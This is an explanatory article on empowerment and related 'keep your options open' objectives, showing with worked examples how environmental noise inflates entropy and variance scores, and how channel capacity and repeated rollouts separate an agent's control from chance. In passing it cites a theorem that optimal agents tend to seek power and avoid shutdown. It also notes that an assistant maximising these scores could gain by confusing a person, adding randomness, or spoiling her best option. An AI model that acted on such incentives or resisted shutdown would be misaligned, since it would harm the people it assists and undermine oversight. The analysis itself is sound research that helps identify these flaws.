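# Telling an agent's control from environmental randomness in objectives that reward keeping options open

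## Background: scoring a situation by the futures open from it

An option-based objective scores a situation by the range of futures open from it, without specifying a goal. For example, a player of the board game Othello might prefer positions that leave her more legal moves, whatever her plan. Since 2005, researchers in artificial life, physics and reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a program learns by acting and collecting numerical rewards) have defined several such objectives mathematically. They have used them to steer simulated agents and, more recently, assistants that help people. Each of these objectives measures how much could happen next, but a great deal can also happen in situations the agent barely controls, such as gambling in a casino.

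The score measures what an agent could do, whether or not it does it. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) gives the example of two agents locked in separate rooms, where only one agent has a key. The agent with the key scores higher even if it never leaves, because it could reach places outside the room.

### Why reward open options

Designers usually direct an artificial agent through a utility function, a rule that assigns a value to each situation. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv objected in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) that somebody has to design and adjust such a function for every new system and task. They wanted a replacement that would apply to any animal or machine, and they noticed that having more options is useful in very different cases. High status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, money lets a person take up more activities, and Othello players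 do well to seek mobility, the number of moves they can make. They proposed the rule of thumb "everything else being equal, keep your options open," which an agent can follow even before it has a specific goal.

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, illustrate this with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they decide this without working out every course their lives might take. Salge and colleagues call what people value here "preparedness" and treat it as a proxy for success at whatever comes up later.

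A rule this general might be expected to produce aimless behaviour. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, tried it on a standard control problem, in which a cart runs along a track with a pole on a hinge on top. Normally the engineer states the goal, which is to keep the pole upright. Here the controller could push the cart left or right, and at each step it chose the push that led to the state from which ten further pushes could make the most difference to the pole's angle. It balanced the pole. An upright pole can still go either way, whereas a pole that starts from rest beyond a critical angle falls whatever the cart does, and there the score drops to zero. (Strictly, a pole that leans a little while swinging back towards the vertical scored 0.07 bits higher than an upright one, but the controller had no way of getting into those states.)

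*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) also gives a mathematical argument that open options serve many goals. It represents a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the world, and considers an agent that pursues that goal perfectly. It proves that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. The core of the proof is a relabelling. Suppose the agent stands at a fork, and the right branch contains a copy of everything on the left, plus something more. If a reward function makes the left branch best, moving its rewards onto the copy produces one that makes the right branch best. So reward functions that favour the right branch are at least as common as those that favour the left.

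The same paper calculates the value of an extra option in a simple case where each destination has a random reward, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An agent that can reach only one destination has an expected reward of 1/2. If it can choose between two, it takes the better one, and its expected reward rises to 2/3, the average of the larger of two such draws.

The theorem covers most goals, but not all. An agent whose goal lies down the branch with fewer options does badly by keeping to the branch with more. Salge and colleagues concede that an agent driven only to keep its options open will never seek out a desired state that offers few of them. Turner and colleagues were examining a worry about advanced AI. The same result applies in many environments where somebody can shut the agent down, which would leave it with no options.

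### From board games to assistants

Counting moves works well enough in Othello. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, their other 2005 paper, explain that it fails elsewhere because different actions may have the same result and the same action may have different results on different occasions. They therefore looked at results instead, and only at those the agent can observe. Their measure, empowerment, is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later observations, or roughly how much the agent could affect what it later observes. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same observation has zero empowerment, while an agent that can reliably bring about either of two distinguishable states has two futures to choose from.

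Klyubin and colleagues first demonstrated empowerment on an endless square grid, where an agent could step to one of four neighbouring cells or stay where it was. Without randomness, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach. The agent could reach 5 cells in one step, 13 in two and 61 in five, so its five-step empowerment was 5.93 bits. They then put a box on the grid, without adding anything about boxes to the formula. An immovable box lowered the empowerment of nearby cells, to 5.86 bits at worst, because it blocked some paths. A box that the agent could see and push raised empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could also control where the box ended up.

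*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) extended empowerment to control problems with continuous states, and describes it as a generalisation of mobility to environments with randomness. Researchers have since applied it well beyond control. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, cite work on how machines discover skills, on social influence and on how people explore.

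A second proposal came from physics. In *Causal Entropic Forces*, Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) defined a force that pushes a system towards states from which it can reach a greater diversity of future paths within a set time. They measured that diversity by causal path entropy, the entropy of the future trajectories that start from a state. In their simulations, the force moved a particle to the centre of its box. Applied to a cart, it swung a hanging pole upright and held it there. In a puzzle modelled on tests of tool use in animals, it made a disc too large to enter a tube knock a smaller disc into the tube, which freed a third disc inside. The definition contains no actions, so it measures the diversity of paths regardless of what makes them diverge.

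Other researchers applied such measures to another agent's options. According to *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), Salge and Polani suggested in 2017 that a robot might not need Asimov's laws if it followed three empowerment heuristics, one of which keeps the human's empowerment high. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, built an assistant on this idea and tested it with real users. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained agents to increase the number of states that another agent can reach. This approach is appealing because the assistant doesn't have to guess what the person wants. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies the idea to language models, which learn to write the predictable parts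 of a program and leave the design decisions to the programmer. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) also accounts for people's limited rationality and combines the power of several people into one score.

### States, actions and chance

All these objectives need a model of how the world changes over time, and most use the one in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. At each time step, the world is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the world moves to the next state s′. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of arriving in s′ after taking action a in state s. The state must include everything about the past that affects the future, so that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each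 action in each state. The horizon is the number of future steps taken into account.

The environment is whatever the agent cannot change at will. For a robot, this usually includes its own motors, sensors and battery.

Sutton and Barto's own example is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low, and these are the only two states. When the battery is low the robot has three actions:

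- If it waits, the battery stays low.
- If it goes home to recharge, the battery is high at the next step.
- If it searches for cans, the battery stays low with probability β. Otherwise the battery runs flat, somebody has to come and rescue the robot, and it starts again with a high charge.

A policy might tell the robot to recharge whenever the battery is low, or to search instead. With a horizon of one step, both "high" and "low" are open from the low state in two very different cases. A robot that can choose between waiting and recharging determines the next state itself, whereas chance determines it for a robot that always searches. If β is 1/2 and the first robot picks its two actions equally often, an observer who recorded only the battery level would see the same frequencies from both robots.

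### Uncertainty in bits

Telling these robots apart takes three quantities from information theory. The first, entropy, is the average uncertainty about a random quantity. For a quantity Y that takes each value y with probability p(y), it is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where the sum runs over all the values Y can take. A fair coin has an entropy of −(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, since one can usually guess the result, and a coin with two heads has none.

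Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once one knows some other quantity X:

H(Y | X) = Σ p(x) H(Y | X = x).

One works out the entropy of Y separately for each value of X, and averages. Mutual information is the difference between the two,

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X),

or the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y.

Let X be the position of a wall switch, and let Y be whether its lamp is on a moment later. Somebody sets the switch up or down at random, with equal probability. If the switch works, the lamp is on half the time, so H(Y) is 1 bit. The position of the switch determines the state of the lamp, so H(Y | X) is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the switch is disconnected and a fair coin decides each time whether the lamp comes on, H(Y) is still 1 bit. But the position of the switch no longer helps predict the lamp, so H(Y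 | X) is also 1 bit and the mutual information is 0. If the switch is loose and the lamp matches it nine times in ten, the mutual information is between 0 and 1 bit.

| What controls the lamp | Entropy of the lamp | Entropy left once one knows the switch | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working switch | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Loose switch, right nine times in ten | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
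| Coin toss, switch disconnected | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Mutual information can be misleading as a sign of control. It depends on how someone uses the switch. If she always leaves it up, the mutual information is 0 even if the switch is wired to the lamp. Mutual information is also symmetric, as Klyubin and colleagues point out, so it does not show which quantity influences the other. If someone looked at the coin-driven lamp and then moved the disconnected switch to match, the mutual information would be a full bit, even though she had no control over the lamp.

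The entropy of the lamp, meanwhile, is 1 bit in every row of the table. An outcome can vary because of the agent's choices or because of chance. Controllable influence is the variation in outcomes that the agent's choice of action accounts for, and environmental randomness is the variation that remains when the agent's actions are held fixed. A measure of variety alone combines the two and cannot show how much each contributes.

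The argument for keeping options open depends on whether the agent or chance selects among them. In Turner and colleagues' calculation, an agent that can pick the better of two destinations has an expected reward of 2/3. If a coin flip determines the destination, the agent gets the better one only half the time, and its expected reward is 1/2, the same as with a single destination.

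## Counting outcomes, entropy and variance: how chance raises each score

The quickest way to score an agent's open options is to ignore its actions and look only at where it might end up. One can count the states it might reach, compute the entropy of its future state, or simulate random runs and compute the variance of the final states. Chance raises all three scores, as two imaginary rooms illustrate.

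The switch room has four switches, each of which opens the way to a different place. The places are numbered 1 to 4 and spaced one metre apart. The dice room also has four switches, but whichever one a person presses, a sixteen-sided die sends her to one of sixteen places, numbered 1 to 16, with equal probability.

The dice room has more possible outcomes, and someone who wants to reach place 9 can only get there from that room. But her choice of switch in the dice room doesn't affect where she ends up. Suppose the place she needs is equally likely to be any of the sixteen. From the switch room she reaches it with probability 1/4, because she can choose any of four of the sixteen places. From the dice room the probability is 1/16.

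### The three scores

Write s for the current state and S′ for the state n steps later. Franzmeyer and colleagues, whose assistant tries to widen the options of another agent (the "leader"), define the leader's discrete choice as the number of states it could be in after n steps:

DC(s) = the number of states s′ with P(S′ = s′ | s) > 0.

This is 4 in the switch room and 16 in the dice room.

A count gives full weight to outcomes that almost never happen. Suppose the switch room develops a fault, so that once in a thousand presses the person lands at random in one of twelve other places. Its count jumps from 4 to 16, level with the dice room. Counting also becomes impractical when there are very many states. For both reasons Franzmeyer and colleagues also define entropic choice, the entropy of the leader's future state:

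EC(s) = H(S′ | s) = −Σ P(S′ = s′ | s) log₂ P(S′ = s′ | s).

Entropic choice is at most the logarithm of discrete choice, and equals it when all the reachable states are equally likely. If the person presses the four switches equally often, entropic choice is 2 bits in the switch room and 4 bits in the dice room. The one-in-a-thousand fault raises the switch room's entropic choice only to 2.01 bits.

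Their third version, immediate choice, looks one step ahead and needs only the leader's policy π:

IC(s) = −Σ π(a | s) log₂ π(a | s).

Immediate choice equals one-step entropic choice if each action has only one possible result and no two actions have the same result. Both conditions hold in the switch room and both fail in the dice room, but immediate choice is 2 bits in each. For the dice room, this is closer to the truth than 4 bits, since the die no longer enters the calculation. It is still too high, because the four switches there give the agent no control and the score should be 0 bits.

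The variance proxy comes from Du and colleagues, who needed a score fast enough to train an assistant while a person was using it. They start from the state in question, simulate several runs with random actions ("rollouts"), and take the variance of the final states, which is the average squared distance from their mean:

proxy(s) = Var(S′), estimated from random rollouts that start in s.

The lunar-landing game experiment used ten rollouts per state and the lander's final positions. For n equally likely places one metre apart, the variance is (n² − 1)/12, which gives 1.25 m² in the switch room and 21.25 m² in the dice room.

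Du and colleagues state that the proxy assumes homogeneous noise (chance adds about the same amount of variation in every state) and a high signal-to-noise ratio (that variation is small compared with the effect of the actions). The dice room violates both assumptions.

### Splitting each score into choice and chance

Let A be the action, or the whole sequence of actions if the horizon is longer than one step. The definition of mutual information, with its terms rearranged and the starting state s left implicit, gives

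H(S′) = I(A; S′) + H(S′ | A).

The first term on the right measures controllable influence, and the second measures environmental randomness. The split is 2 = 2 + 0 bits in the switch room and 4 = 0 + 4 bits in the dice room.

Entropic choice is the sum of the two terms, so an assistant that maximises it gains as much from one bit of noise as from one bit of control. Empowerment depends on the difference H(S′) − H(S′ | A). According to *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent rewarded for this difference maximises the overall entropy of the next state and minimises that state's entropy given the action. It therefore seeks places where many outcomes are possible and it can predict which one will follow from its action. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023) say explicitly in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* that empowerment concerns intentional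 control and excludes the diversity of states that comes from randomness in the system.

Variance splits in the same way. Let m(A) be the average outcome of action A, and μ the average outcome overall. Then

S′ − μ = (S′ − m(A)) + (m(A) − μ).

Square both sides and take the average. The cross term vanishes, because for any fixed action the first bracket averages to zero. What remains is

Var(S′) = E[Var(S′ | A)] + Var(E[S′ | A]).

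The first term is the variance within each action, averaged over the actions, and comes from chance. The second is the variance of the average outcome across actions, and comes from the agent. In the switch room, all of the variance (1.25) is between actions. In the dice room, every switch has the same average outcome, 8.5, so all of the variance (21.25) is within actions.

Franzmeyer and colleagues note that when the leader's actions come from its own policy, empowerment equals entropic choice minus H(S′ | A), and that the two are equal when transitions are deterministic. They left out the subtraction because their assistant is supposed to learn by watching. To estimate another agent's empowerment, it would need to know that agent's possible actions and have a simulator in which to try them.

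They did remove another source of irrelevant variety, the assistant's own movement. The assistant shares a world with the leader, so it could raise the entropy of the joint state just by moving at random. To prevent this, they condition on the assistant's actions and score H(S′ | assistant's actions), which still includes the world's randomness.

### When the shortcuts are safe

If each action has only one possible result, H(S′ | A) and the within-action variance are both zero, and the agent controls all the variation in outcomes. Counting outcomes then gives the right answer, as it did on Klyubin and colleagues' grid.

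It gives the right answer even from a sample. With long action sequences there are too many to try, so Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, tried m of them at random and counted the distinct end states. In a deterministic world a single visit proves that the agent can reach a state reliably, because the same sequence will lead there again. The only error is that some states go unseen, so the estimate comes out low. If a random sequence ends in state s′ with probability p(s′), the expected number of states found is approximately

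(number of reachable states) − Σ (1 − p(s′))^m.

With ten equally likely end states, ten samples include about 6.5 different states on average. If one state has probability 0.91 and the other nine have 0.01 each, a hundred samples include about 6.7.

Du and colleagues adapted their proxy from this method. In a grid world, they sampled 1,000 trajectories and took the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. For continuous positions, where almost every rollout ends somewhere new, they replaced the count with the variance. Counting end states is sound as long as moves on the grid are deterministic, but with noise, a single visit to a state no longer shows that the agent can return to it. In the dice room, for example, one visit to place 9 doesn't show whether the person could go there again.

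Even in deterministic worlds, entropy and variance are less exact than the count. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that an agent choosing its actions uniformly will generally not reach all its end states equally often, because several paths may lead to the same one. An agent that twice steps up or down at random ends two steps up, two steps down, or back where it started, with probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The entropy is 1.5 bits, slightly under the log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits it could achieve by choosing its paths so that all three end states were equally likely. Variance measures how far apart the end states are rather than how many there are. A room with two switches that lead to places ten metres apart has half as many destinations as the switch room, but its variance is 25, twenty times as large.

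Noise does not distort the ranking of states if it is the same everywhere. Suppose the outcome is the effect of the action plus a random disturbance whose distribution does not depend on the state or the action. Then H(S′ | A) is the entropy of the disturbance, and the within-action variance is its variance. Both are constants that raise every state's score by the same amount, so an agent that compares states will choose as it would have without them.

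In addition to homogeneous noise, Du and colleagues need a high signal-to-noise ratio, because they estimate the variance from few rollouts. If the final positions follow a normal distribution, an estimate from ten rollouts typically misses the true variance by about 47 per cent. If the agent's actions account for a variance of 1 in one state and 2 in another, and noise adds a variance of 100 in both, the true totals are 101 and 102. Estimates of these totals scatter by about 48, so they will put the two states in the wrong order almost half the time.

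### When noise reverses the ranking

Noise that differs between states is a more serious problem, because more rollouts don't help. A state that offers more control than another still gets a lower total variance whenever the other state's extra noise exceeds the first state's extra control. The same goes for entropy.

The dice room is an extreme case because its switches do nothing. A slippery room is a milder case. It has two working switches, which take the person to places 1 and 2, but the floor is icy, so she then slides by −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2 metres with equal probability. The table assumes that she presses all the switches in a room equally often.

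| | Switch room | Slippery room | Dice room |
|---|---|---|---|
| States reachable | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| Entropy of the outcome | 2 bits | 2.52 bits | 4 bits |
| – due to her choice | 2 bits | 0.20 bits | 0 bits |
| – due to chance | 0 bits | 2.32 bits | 4 bits |
| Variance of the outcome | 1.25 | 2.25 | 21.25 |
| – due to her choice | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| – due to chance | 0 | 2 | 21.25 |

All three scores rank the dice room first and the switch room last. Ranking the rooms only by the part of each score due to the person's choice reverses the order. An assistant that used any of these scores and could move her between rooms would take her out of the switch room. It would also have a reason to make the floor icy if it could, because the added randomness would raise the score.

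Du and colleagues list sensitivity to noise that varies between states among the proxy's limitations. Such noise is common where other agents are present. In *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, Salge, Glackin and Polani simulated two round agents on a flat surface. The first agent could turn by one of five angles at each of four steps, which gives 625 action sequences. They ran each sequence ten times from every starting position to estimate how much the first agent could control its own final position and speed.

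The second agent steered at random in one version, moved in a straight line that the first agent could predict in another, and stayed still in a third. The ten runs of a sequence had different outcomes only in the random version. In that version, starting positions that led to a collision had substantially lower empowerment than in the other two, and an agent that maximised its empowerment avoided collisions without being told to. An earlier version of Salge and colleagues' method could not have produced this result, because it assumed the same level of noise in every state. The variance of final positions would also include the random bounces, so an agent that maximised the variance proxy could have a reason to seek collisions.

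There is a proved case of an entropy objective preferring chance. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe an agent that makes one choice and then stays where it lands. The action TEST takes it with certainty to one of two end states, and which of them it is depends on a fact about the world that the agent doesn't know. The action RANDOM takes it to either one with equal probability. The objective is the entropy of the states the agent occupies over time, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later times less weight. If the agent chooses TEST with probability p, its score is

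h(γ) + γ h((1 + p)/2),

where h(x) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x. The score is highest at p = 0 for every γ, so every agent that maximises it chooses RANDOM. With γ = 0.9 it gets 1.37 bits, against 0.47 for TEST. Viteri and colleagues are concerned with exploration, and their complaint is that the agent passes up the action that would have taught it something. But the extra 0.9 bits come entirely from the coin toss. On any single run the agent sees one end state and stays there, just as it would have after TEST.

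A related difficulty in curiosity research is the noisy-TV problem. An agent rewarded for observations it can't predict may settle in front of a television showing static, because the static stays unpredictable however long the agent watches. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) distinguishes a television that is already on from one that the agent switches on with a remote control. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (2026) presents a way to maximise the entropy of the states an agent visits, but acknowledges that the method is poorly suited to noisy-TV problems.

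### Indecision also looks like choice

Chance in the environment is one source of spurious options. Another is the person herself, because entropic choice depends on how she actually behaves:

P(S′ = s′ | s) = Σ π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a),

where the sum runs over her actions. Return to the switch room, where nothing is left to chance, and suppose she wants to go to place 3. If she always presses switch 3, her entropic choice is 0 bits. If she presses it nine times in ten and otherwise hits one of the other three at random, it is 0.63 bits. If she has no idea where she wants to go and presses anything, it is 2 bits. The room offers her the same four places in every case.

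So an assistant that maximises entropic choice scores well when the person is undecided, tired or clumsy, and it could raise the score by confusing her. Subtracting H(S′ | A) doesn't fix this, because that term is already zero in the switch room. The result is the mutual information, which also depends on her habits, as it did with the lamp. Empowerment avoids this by taking the maximum of the mutual information over all probability distributions over her actions.

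Franzmeyer and colleagues assume that the leader is "Boltzmann-rational", meaning that she takes better actions more often but takes every action sometimes. Discrete choice therefore stays at 4 as long as she presses each switch occasionally, but the entropy still depends on how often she presses each one. In one of their games, they calculate immediate choice by converting the leader's estimated value Q(s, a) for each action into a probability proportional to e^Q(s, a). If switch 3 is worth 4 to her and the others are worth 0, she presses switch 3 about 95 per cent of the time, and her immediate choice is 0.38 bits. If somebody removes whatever she wanted at place 3, all four switches are worth 0, so she presses them equally often and her immediate choice rises to 2 bits. An assistant could therefore increase this score by making her best option worse.

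In the games that Franzmeyer and colleagues tested, by contrast, the leader had higher immediate choice in the situations where it earned more reward. A leader with several apples within reach has more options worth choosing between than one that has to wait for help. But the formula gives several good options the same score as several worthless ones.

Franzmeyer and colleagues had the leader move uniformly at random when they mapped discrete and entropic choice across a small grid, so its preferences did not affect the calculation. An assistant that learns by watching the leader can't make it move this way. Their assistant records how often each state follows each other state and computes the n-step distribution from those frequencies. The frequencies reflect both the leader's habits and the randomness of the environment, and they don't show which of the two made a given transition uncertain.

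### A cheap repair: run each action sequence more than once

The variance proxy runs each random action sequence once, so two rollouts may end in different places because of the actions or because of chance. Someone with a simulator can estimate how much of the variation comes from chance by running the same sequence again from the same state, which takes little extra work.

Suppose we draw K action sequences at random, run each one N times, and average the final states for each sequence. Let B be the sample variance of the K averages. Averaging cancels much of the noise, so B mostly reflects the difference that the actions make.

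Some noise survives, because an average of N rollouts is still partly a matter of luck. Statisticians have studied this calculation closely, since they use it to find out how much of the variation in a simulation's output one of its inputs explains. Write V for the true between-action variance and W for the average within-action variance. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation*, show that the expected value of B is

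V + W/N.

With N = 1 this is V + W, the total variance, so the original proxy is the special case with no repetition. The error shrinks towards zero as N grows, but this can take many repeats. After ten repeats, the dice room still has an expected score of 21.25/10 ≈ 2.13, higher than the switch room's 1.25. The two rooms tie at 17 repeats, and the switch room scores higher from 18 onwards.

It is better to subtract the error. The N runs of each sequence also provide an estimate of the within-action variance, namely their sample variance. Call the average of these over all K sequences Ŵ. Then

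B − Ŵ/N

has the expected value V exactly, for any N of two or more. Goda (2016), in *Computing the variance of a conditional expectation via non-nested Monte Carlo*, gives this estimator in a more general form and credits it to Sun and colleagues. It can come out negative, and in the dice room it often will, since it has to average zero.

Goda's own proposal needs only two runs per action sequence. It calculates the sample covariance between the first and second runs across sequences. The two runs of each sequence use the same actions but have independent randomness, so only the actions can make their outcomes vary together, and the expected covariance is V. This is the full 1.25 in the switch room, where both runs always end in the same place, and zero in the dice room.

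An assistant limited to ten rollouts per state, like the one in the lunar-landing game, could run five sequences twice each. Its estimates would be right on average, but any single estimate would be unreliable. With five pairs, the estimate for the dice room has a standard deviation of 21.25/√4 ≈ 10.6, and reducing that to 0.5 would take about 1,800 pairs. The correction removes the systematic preference for noisy states, but it still takes many rollouts to tell that a noisy state offers no control.

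The best way to divide a fixed number of rollouts between new sequences and repeats depends on the method. Zhang and Chen find that without the subtraction, the number of repeats has to grow with the total number of rollouts, and ten times as many rollouts cut the mean squared error by a factor of about 4.6. With the subtraction, a fixed number of repeats is enough, and the same increase cuts the error tenfold. *Regularizing nested Monte Carlo Sobol' index estimators* (2022) shows that the best number of repeats for its own estimators depends on the within-action variance, which isn't known beforehand. It estimates that variance from preliminary runs, then reuses those runs in the main calculation. The noise an assistant faces may differ from state to state, so it might have to estimate the variance separately in each.

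Between-action variance also misses some kinds of control, because it compares only the average outcomes of actions. Suppose one switch leaves the person where she is, and another throws her five metres to the left or right with equal probability. Both switches have the same average outcome, so the between-action variance is zero, and more runs would not change that. Yet she controls whether she is thrown, though not in which direction. Her final position shows which switch she pressed, so if she presses them equally often, the mutual information is one bit.

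## Channel capacity: counting only the outcomes that actions can select

Mutual information registers whether the person is thrown, but it also depends on how often she presses each switch. Klyubin and colleagues removed this dependence by defining empowerment as the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s) = max [H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)],

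where the maximum runs over all probability distributions for the action A. In information theory, a channel is any process that turns an input into an output with fixed probabilities, and this maximum is its capacity. For a noisy telephone line, the capacity is the highest rate at which the line can carry messages reliably. Here the input is the action and the output is the state n steps later. If n is greater than one, A stands for a whole sequence of actions, which the agent fixes in advance.

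The person's empowerment is 2 bits in the switch room, a maximum she reaches by pressing all four switches equally often. It is 0 in the dice room, where her choices make no difference. It stays at 0.2 bits in the slippery room, because only one landing in five can be traced to the switch she pressed. The rare fault that raised the switch room's count from 4 to 16 lowers her empowerment there from 2 bits to 1.998.

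The loose lamp switch, which fails 10 per cent of the time, has a capacity of 0.53 bits. This is the mutual information it had when the person used both positions equally often, and no other way of using it gives more. If the switch failed half the time, the capacity would be zero. If it failed every time, the capacity would be a full bit again, because she could control the lamp by setting the switch to the opposite position.

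The probabilities in the definition must describe what happens when somebody sets the action deliberately. Salge and colleagues warn that observed frequencies can be used only if the outcome doesn't influence the action and nothing else influences both. This condition fails if the person moves the disconnected switch to match the coin-driven lamp, because the lamp then influences the switch. If she sets the switch without looking at the lamp, the two match only half the time, and the capacity is zero.

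### What the maximising distribution is for

The action distribution that attains the maximum is used to measure capacity, and the agent need not act according to it afterwards. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020) therefore distinguish two distributions in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*. The "source" distribution maximises the mutual information and is used only to compute a state's empowerment. The agent's policy determines what it does and steers it towards states with high empowerment.

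In the simplest scheme, the agent predicts where each available action would lead, computes the empowerment of each resulting state, and takes the action with the highest expected value. Klyubin and colleagues' cart considered all 1,024 sequences of ten pushes to score a state, then made a single push. An agent that maximises its empowerment could stay in the switch room forever without pressing anything.

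This also deals with the undecided person, whose indecision raised her entropic choice. Her empowerment in the switch room is 2 bits whether she always presses switch 3 or presses at random, so an assistant gains nothing by confusing her. Removing whatever she wanted at place 3 doesn't change her empowerment either, because the four switches still lead to four places, so the assistant is neither rewarded nor penalized for doing it.

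### Why a uniform distribution is not enough

Assuming that an agent picks all its actions equally often avoids the search for a maximum, but it can understate the agent's control. Jung, Polani and Stone give an example in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*. Suppose an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. If it chooses uniformly, it nearly always ends up in the first state, and the mutual information is only about 0.05 nats. (A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits.) Yet the agent can reach either state at will. The maximising distribution gives the hundredth action a probability of one half, and the capacity is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

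Long horizons often produce lopsided cases like this. In another of their examples, an agent can stay where it is or step into a trap with no way out. Over one step, choosing actions uniformly gives 1 bit of mutual information. Over five steps, 31 of the 32 action sequences end in the trap, so the mutual information under uniform choice falls to 0.2 bits. The capacity remains 1 bit at every horizon because the agent can still decide whether to end up in the trap.

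### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

In the cases so far, symmetry gave the best distribution over actions. In general, finding it requires a search, and the standard method is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, published in 1972. Suppose a person is standing at a ditch. If she waits, she stays on the near side. If she jumps, she gets across half the time and otherwise stays on the near side.

1. Start with any distribution that gives every action some probability, such as one half each for waiting and jumping.
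2. Work out how often each outcome then occurs. She ends up on the near side with probability 3/4 and on the far side with probability 1/4.
3. Score each action by how far its outcomes differ from that overall distribution: d(a) = Σ p(s′ | a) log₂ [p(s′ | a) / p(s′)], summed over the outcomes. Waiting scores log₂(1 / 0.75) = 0.415, and jumping scores ½ log₂(0.5 / 0.25) + ½ log₂(0.5 / 0.75) = 0.208.
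4. Multiply each action's probability by 2 to the power of its score, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the average score, which is the mutual information, stops changing.

| Round | Probability of jumping | Score for waiting | Score for jumping | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 bits |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 bits |
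| 2 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 bits |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 bits |

The algorithm moves probability from jumping to waiting because a jump has an uncertain result. It stops when both actions score the same, since no further shift would help. The capacity always lies between the average score and the highest score, so from the first row we already know it is between 0.311 and 0.415 bits.

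Each new probability is a multiple of the old one, so an action that starts with probability zero stays at zero. Salge and colleagues warn against such a start for this reason. In a deterministic world, a single round is enough, because it makes all the reachable outcomes equally likely. In the example with a hundred actions, that round raises the probability of the one action that leads to a different outcome from 0.01 to 0.5. In the dice room, every score is zero from the start.

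Jung and colleagues computed three-step empowerment for a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid, where each move has a 20 per cent chance of going in a random direction. The values they plot range from 1.55 to 2.75 nats, equivalent to choosing without error among about 5 and 16 outcomes respectively. Empowerment was generally high in the middle of the grid and low in the corners. It also rose near a waiting passenger and, once the passenger was aboard, near the destination, because a pickup or drop-off gave the taxi another way to change the state.

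### Continuous outcomes and Gaussian noise

Empowerment over continuous quantities, such as position and speed, is finite only if something limits it. If every slightly different push led to a slightly different position, and the agent could tell all these positions apart, it would have infinitely many outcomes to choose from.

The simplest limited case has a formula. Let the outcome be S′ = A + Z, where the agent chooses A with a variance of at most P (the signal power), and Z is normally distributed noise with variance N that doesn't depend on the action. The capacity is

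C = ½ log₂(1 + P/N).

Suppose the signal power is 1 in two states, and the noise power is 0.1 in one and 10 in the other. The total variances are 1.1 and 11, so the variance proxy is ten times as high in the noisy state. The capacities are 1.73 bits and 0.07 bits, so capacity is about 25 times as high in the quiet state. If the noise were equal in every state, both measures would give the same ranking.

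The researcher has to choose both the limit on signal power, P, and the noise level, N. Salge and colleagues note that without a cap on P, the capacity is arbitrarily large. Simulators are often deterministic, which makes N zero. Jung and colleagues add a little artificial noise in such cases, and Tiomkin and colleagues include observation noise, which sets how finely the agent can tell end states apart. When N is already small, cutting N tenfold adds about 1.66 bits for each dimension the agent controls. An empowerment value from a deterministic simulator therefore means little by itself, and one can compare states only under the same assumed noise.

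A little noise can be useful. Salge and colleagues describe a method by Anthony and colleagues that keeps only the few action sequences that contribute most to empowerment, then extends them. Without noise, two sequences that end in neighbouring places contribute as much as two that end far apart. With some noise, neighbouring outcomes become harder to tell apart, so the method tends to keep sequences with clearly different results.

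An agent usually affects several quantities at once, so the formula becomes S′ = TA + Z, where T is a matrix. A standard decomposition splits this into separate one-dimensional channels. The maximising distribution divides the signal power among them by a rule called water-filling. Power goes to the quietest channel first and reaches a noisier one only when signal plus noise in the quiet channel has risen to the noisier channel's noise level. For example, if the total power is 1 and two equally responsive channels have noise of 0.1 and 10, all the power goes to the quiet one. The capacity is 1.73 bits, the same as for the quiet channel alone.

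Real systems are rarely linear. Tiomkin and colleagues handle this by treating the effects of small actions as small deviations from the path the system would follow if left alone. Empowerment is then high where the system is sensitive to a slight push, as an upright pendulum is.

### Avoiding unpredictable neighbours

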